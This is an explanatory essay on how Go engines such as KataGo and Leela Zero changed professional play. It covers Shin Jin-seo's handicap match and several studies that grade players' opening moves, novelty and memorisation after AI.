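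The scores are not a reliable way to get a more exact figure, because Shin's starting lead let him play cautiously. He could give up points to simplify the position, but in an even game any small loss would put him behind. Shin finished the third game only seven points below his starting lead, about the value of normal komi, so perhaps he could have played KataGo closely as Black in an even game without komi. Morse mentioned this calculation but said he didn't believe it. Live in the Future makes a similar calculation for the whole match and finds a gap that shrinks from more than 18 points to 13.5 and then to 7 as Shin plays more cautiously.

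KataGo was also not set up to be as difficult as possible. It trained for its handicap mode by playing games in which one side could search much more than the other. The side with more search learned to try aggressive moves that a weaker opponent might not answer correctly. Morse understood that the organisers had turned this mode down, so he found the odd approach in the first game very hard to explain. Shin said afterwards that AI is "too perfect" and won't gamble even when it is losing, though KataGo would gamble more with the mode turned up.

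The 20-second limit probably mattered less, since a fast computer can make tens of thousands of visits in that time. Still, viewers who ran KataGo for longer at home found different moves in the middle-game fight of the second game, some of which might have been harder for Shin to answer.

The sponsors intend to hold the match every year. Morse expects them to let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns next time and switch on the handicap mode, but keep the two stones. Shin told Edaily that he would like to try again under less favourable conditions.

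## What studies of professional games show

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo tested one player over three games. Three large studies used an engine to grade the moves in thousands of games, to find out whether professionals in general have improved. One covers only Korean professionals, and the other two cover all the main Go countries. None of the studies records how much each player used an engine or separates the national team from other professionals, so they can't show whether the team's programme worked.

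### Korean players before and after Leela Zero

In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For each move, they measured how much lower the win rate was than it would have been after the engine's preferred move. This gap was smaller for winners than for losers, which suggests that it measures something about good play.

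AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 barely changed the gap, which shrank clearly only after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. The improvement came in moves 1 to 50, and the researchers found none in moves 51 to 140.

The researchers attributed the delay to what players could see. AlphaGo's games showed players which moves it had chosen, but not which ones it had considered and rejected. With Leela Zero, players could also follow the program's analysis. The researchers concluded that people learn much more from an AI when they can observe its reasoning than when they see only its actions.

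The timing fits this explanation but also fits others. Players may have needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's games. Leela Zero let them analyse their own games, which may have taught them more than studying AlphaGo's did. The word "reasoning" overstates what the program shows, which is a tree of moves with a number at the end of each branch.

The study also used players on compulsory military service as a comparison group, since they have little chance to study with an engine. They are probably the closest thing to a control group in Korean Go, but an imperfect one, because they also go without tournaments and practice partners.

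### Decision quality and novelty since 1950

Two of the same researchers then joined Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths to study a much longer period. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game, and KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for every move. Their measure of decision quality is

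decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move).

In the invented analysis screen shown earlier, the engine's choice, A, had a win rate of 54.0 percent, and the player's move, C, had 44.6 percent after a proper search. The difference is 9.4 percentage points, so C scores 90.6. Move B, at 52.8 percent, would have scored 98.8.

Professionals' average decision quality stayed almost flat for 66 years, then rose after 2016–17 by about 0.6 percentage points of win rate per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a typical professional now loses about 18 fewer percentage points in total over that part of the game.

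To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first departed from the record at move 10 scores 50. The score jumped after 2016–17, although it should normally drift down as the database grows to contain more sequences. The paper's main text shows the jump on a graph but gives no figure for it. According to a news report excerpted in the Life in 19x19 thread *AI makes humans better*, 62 percent of games showed innovative strategies in 2016 and 88 percent in 2018, but the excerpt doesn't define "innovative".

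The next step was to compare the novel move in each game with all the other moves. The table gives the paper's estimates, adjusted for player and move number, as differences from known moves played before AI.

| | Before AI | After AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

Novel moves used to be clearly worse than known ones, but the estimates now put them only about 0.1 points behind. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contribute more to decision quality than known moves do, but only their improvement is larger.

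Novelty seems unlikely to explain much of the overall gain. By this definition, a game has only one novel move among the 60 analysed. Novel moves improved more than others, but they directly account for only about 3 percent of the average rise. A new move early on might lead to better moves afterwards, but the comparison doesn't test that, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

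### Who improved, and in which part of the game

The third study, by Choi and colleagues, covers a shorter period in more detail. Its latest version, from January 2025, uses the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games played by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019, a total of 749,190 moves. Leela Zero took about three months to evaluate them.

Before engines became public, each move lowered a player's win rate by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5 percent. The researchers date the change from February 2017, when Leela gained its AlphaGo-style network, eight months before the release of Leela Zero. But they estimate that the improvement was only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter, so most of it came after Leela Zero's release, as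 in the Korean study.

Players also made fewer bad mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The number of errors fell by about a third, so a player who used to make one in the opening every six games would now make one every nine. The largest drop from a single move in a game shrank by 22 percent.

Younger players improved more. The researchers split the players at the median age, just under 27 in February 2017, and found that the younger half gained 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move than the older half. The younger half also matched the engine's first choice more often, by half a move in every 15. Improvement was greatest in games between two young players.

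Players in China and Korea improved significantly more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. An expert interviewed for the study said that people in Japan regard Go as an art. The comparison with Japan is the study's most direct evidence about Korea, but it groups Korean players with Chinese players, so it can't help explain Korea's lead over China.

Weaker professionals improved slightly more than strong ones. The loss per move fell by up to 49 percent among the lowest-ranked players and up to 45 percent among the top tenth. The quality of the program probably mattered, since even the best players had plenty to learn. Choi and colleagues looked for a similar improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals, and found none.

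### How much of the gain is memorised openings?

A competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the 2023 study shows very little real improvement. In the blogger's view, professionals have memorised the engine's recommended openings and play no better once those run out. The blogger estimates that a player in a typical tournament game has to make only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and says the important ones come later. The 2023 study stopped at move 60 because *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) had found that the improvement was concentrated early in the game.

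The 2023 team had expected this objection and tested it in several ways. The roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, which would not be expected if players were only copying. Replies to an opponent who had just deviated from the engine's choice improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, which players could not simply have memorised, because by move 21, 99 percent of games no longer match any sequence in the database.

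tuesdaybornwhale replies that this reasoning works for chess but not for Go. Chess players memorise positions of the whole board, while Go players memorise josekis one corner at a time. In a practice game that the blogger describes, the full sequence was new by move 7, yet at move 36 neither player had made a move that was unfamiliar in its own corner. Early positions also tend to offer more than ten moves that the engine rates almost equally. A player can depart from its first choice and still be playing from memory, and so can the opponent who replies.

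*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) supports this objection. It examined the first eight moves played in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of the total before engines and as much as 37 percent afterwards. The most common pattern of the engine era had hardly ever appeared before, and it soon reached 18.7 percent. On a standard measure of concentration, the change is equivalent to a drop from about 200 equally popular patterns to about 20.

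Games could therefore become more novel and more alike at the same time. If everyone learns the same few new josekis and combines them differently around the board, almost every game will count as novel early on, even though each corner looks familiar. According to the 2025 paper, players also spent less time on these patterns and saved it for later in the game, as people do when they already know the moves.

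The 2023 team's last test has the same weakness. The team added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated them just before strong AI arrived, and found that the rise in novelty hardly changed. At 60 moves a game, that is only about 10,000 openings, so a professional could easily have learned every corner pattern from an engine and still played a whole-board sequence that wasn't among those openings.

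None of the studies can establish exactly what share of the improvement players memorised, but Choi and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how early it came. The younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. Multiplying each average by the number of moves suggests that about two thirds of the total extra gain came in the first 30. Over the other 150 moves, it averaged about 0.02 points per move, a tenth as much. This calculation is rough and covers only the difference between younger and older players, but it agrees with the Korean study's finding of no improvement after move 50.

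Even so, tuesdaybornwhale goes too far in suggesting that humans have stagnated. A player who memorises a better opening reaches a better position, which the opponent has to deal with. Win rate is also a poor measure of mistakes once one side is far ahead, as the blogger notes, and this is common late in the game. It is still fair to compare the same stage of the game before and after AI, so the studies should have detected a large improvement in the middle game but could have missed a small one.

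### Grading players with the engines they study

The measured improvement may also partly reflect players adopting the engine's choices without becoming stronger. Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but the engine rates one of them half a percentage point higher. If half the players chose each move before AI and all of them then switched to the higher-rated one, the average grade would rise by a quarter of a point. An average gain of 0.6 or 0.76 points is small enough for this effect to matter.

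Using a different engine helps only a little. The 2023 study used KataGo, Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, and both found an improvement. But the two engines learned in much the same way and may share some biases, and professionals study with both.

Game results are a better check because they don't depend on the engine's evaluations. In games between the younger and older groups, the younger players won 53.1 percent in 2015–16 and 58.5 percent in 2017–19. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, as teenagers matured and older players declined. After adjusting for rank and individual players, the researchers estimated the increase at 2.4 percentage points. They attribute about a fifth of that to better opening moves, so the engine's grades are linked to actual results, but only modestly.

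The improvement also looks modest when converted into points on the board. tuesdaybornwhale reports that on an empty board, changing komi by one point moves White's win rate from 44 to 60 percent. At 16 percentage points per point of score, the gain per player is about 0.7 points over the first 30 moves in the third study and a little over one point over the first 60 moves in the 2023 study. One point can decide a close professional game, but it is far less than the roughly 18 points Shin Jin-seo received from KataGo.

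### Learning from a teacher that gives no reasons

In a 2021 interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo said that once players had engines, going over a game together to find the mistakes became almost meaningless. A move that takes the win rate from 60 to 40 percent is an error, and one that takes it from 80 to 20 is a critical mistake. The engine finds mistakes more reliably than a group of professionals could, but the group's discussion also explained why a move was a mistake, which win rates don't do.

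Kim Chae-young has tried to rebuild her intuition without such reasons. "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension," she told Michelle Kim. A reader's comment on Henrik Karlsson's website suggests how this might work. A player who tries moves and sees the engine refute them gets a lot of concentrated practice at recognising patterns, and may improve without being able to say why.

This kind of intuition should help most in positions that resemble ones a player has studied, while general principles would also help in unfamiliar ones. If Nam Chi-hyung is right that leading players haven't yet found such principles, that would explain why the studies show so much improvement in openings, where the same patterns recur, and so little later in the game.

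Some of what a Go network learns corresponds to ideas that players already have. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected about 10,000 games with written human commentary. They ran the positions through two networks, one trained to imitate people and one trained by reinforcement learning, and recorded the networks' internal activity. A simple classifier could use this activity to predict better than chance whether the commentator had used a Go term such as *atari*, a threat to capture stones on the next move. Activity from the later layers gave the best predictions.

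This method can find only concepts that already have names, and the principles Nam is looking for presumably don't have names yet. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind looked for new concepts in chess. According to Michelle Kim, they extracted them from AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, and taught them to grandmasters through puzzles. Go players would benefit from similar work.

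Players still have to work out for themselves why an engine's moves are good, which may favour the strongest. In the 2025 study of corner patterns, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. The researchers argue that top players adopt the engine's patterns more readily because they understand how to continue from them. Weaker professionals' moves nonetheless improved slightly more, since weaker players had more mistakes to remove.

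### Access for women professionals

Every professional can train with the same engines, which should matter most to players who had trouble finding good training partners. In chess, Gaessler and Piezunka, whose 2023 study Choi and colleagues discuss, found that early computers helped weaker players with few opportunities to train. The comparison is partial because those computers cost money and spread over decades, while the strong Go engines were free and reached everyone at nearly the same time.

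Nam and Kim Chae-young, who both know the professional scene well, give plausible accounts of how engines have helped women in Korean Go, but nobody has yet shown the benefit in the game records. Choi and colleagues had data on each player's gender but reported their main results by skill. It would be fairly easy to compare women's and men's improvement after 2017. The comparison would need to account for age, because a group with more young players would probably improve faster anyway.

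### How far have players advanced?

Lee Sedol gave a much larger estimate of progress at a conference in Seoul in September 2026. According to Jang Min-kwon of the Financial News, he called the difference between his own strength and Shin Jin-seo's "heaven and earth" and said he would need handicap stones against Shin. He attributed the gap to the enormous progress of AI. In his view, a player who understands just three out of ten AI moves can be among the top-ranked, and after years of study players have begun to play a human kind of Go again.

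As a commenter quoted on Karlsson's website pointed out, the research doesn't show that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest players before AI, an even bigger claim that the site's readers discussed. The study covered only the first 30 moves, so it can't show who would win the whole game.

Lee's estimate is also far larger than any gain in the three studies, since a point or so in the opening is worth much less than a handicap stone. Shin may have improved much more than the average professional, especially in the middle game, where averages could hide one exceptional player. But Lee retired in 2019 and was comparing himself with the world number one, so his estimate also reflects his own years away from competition and the talent Shin would have had without an engine.
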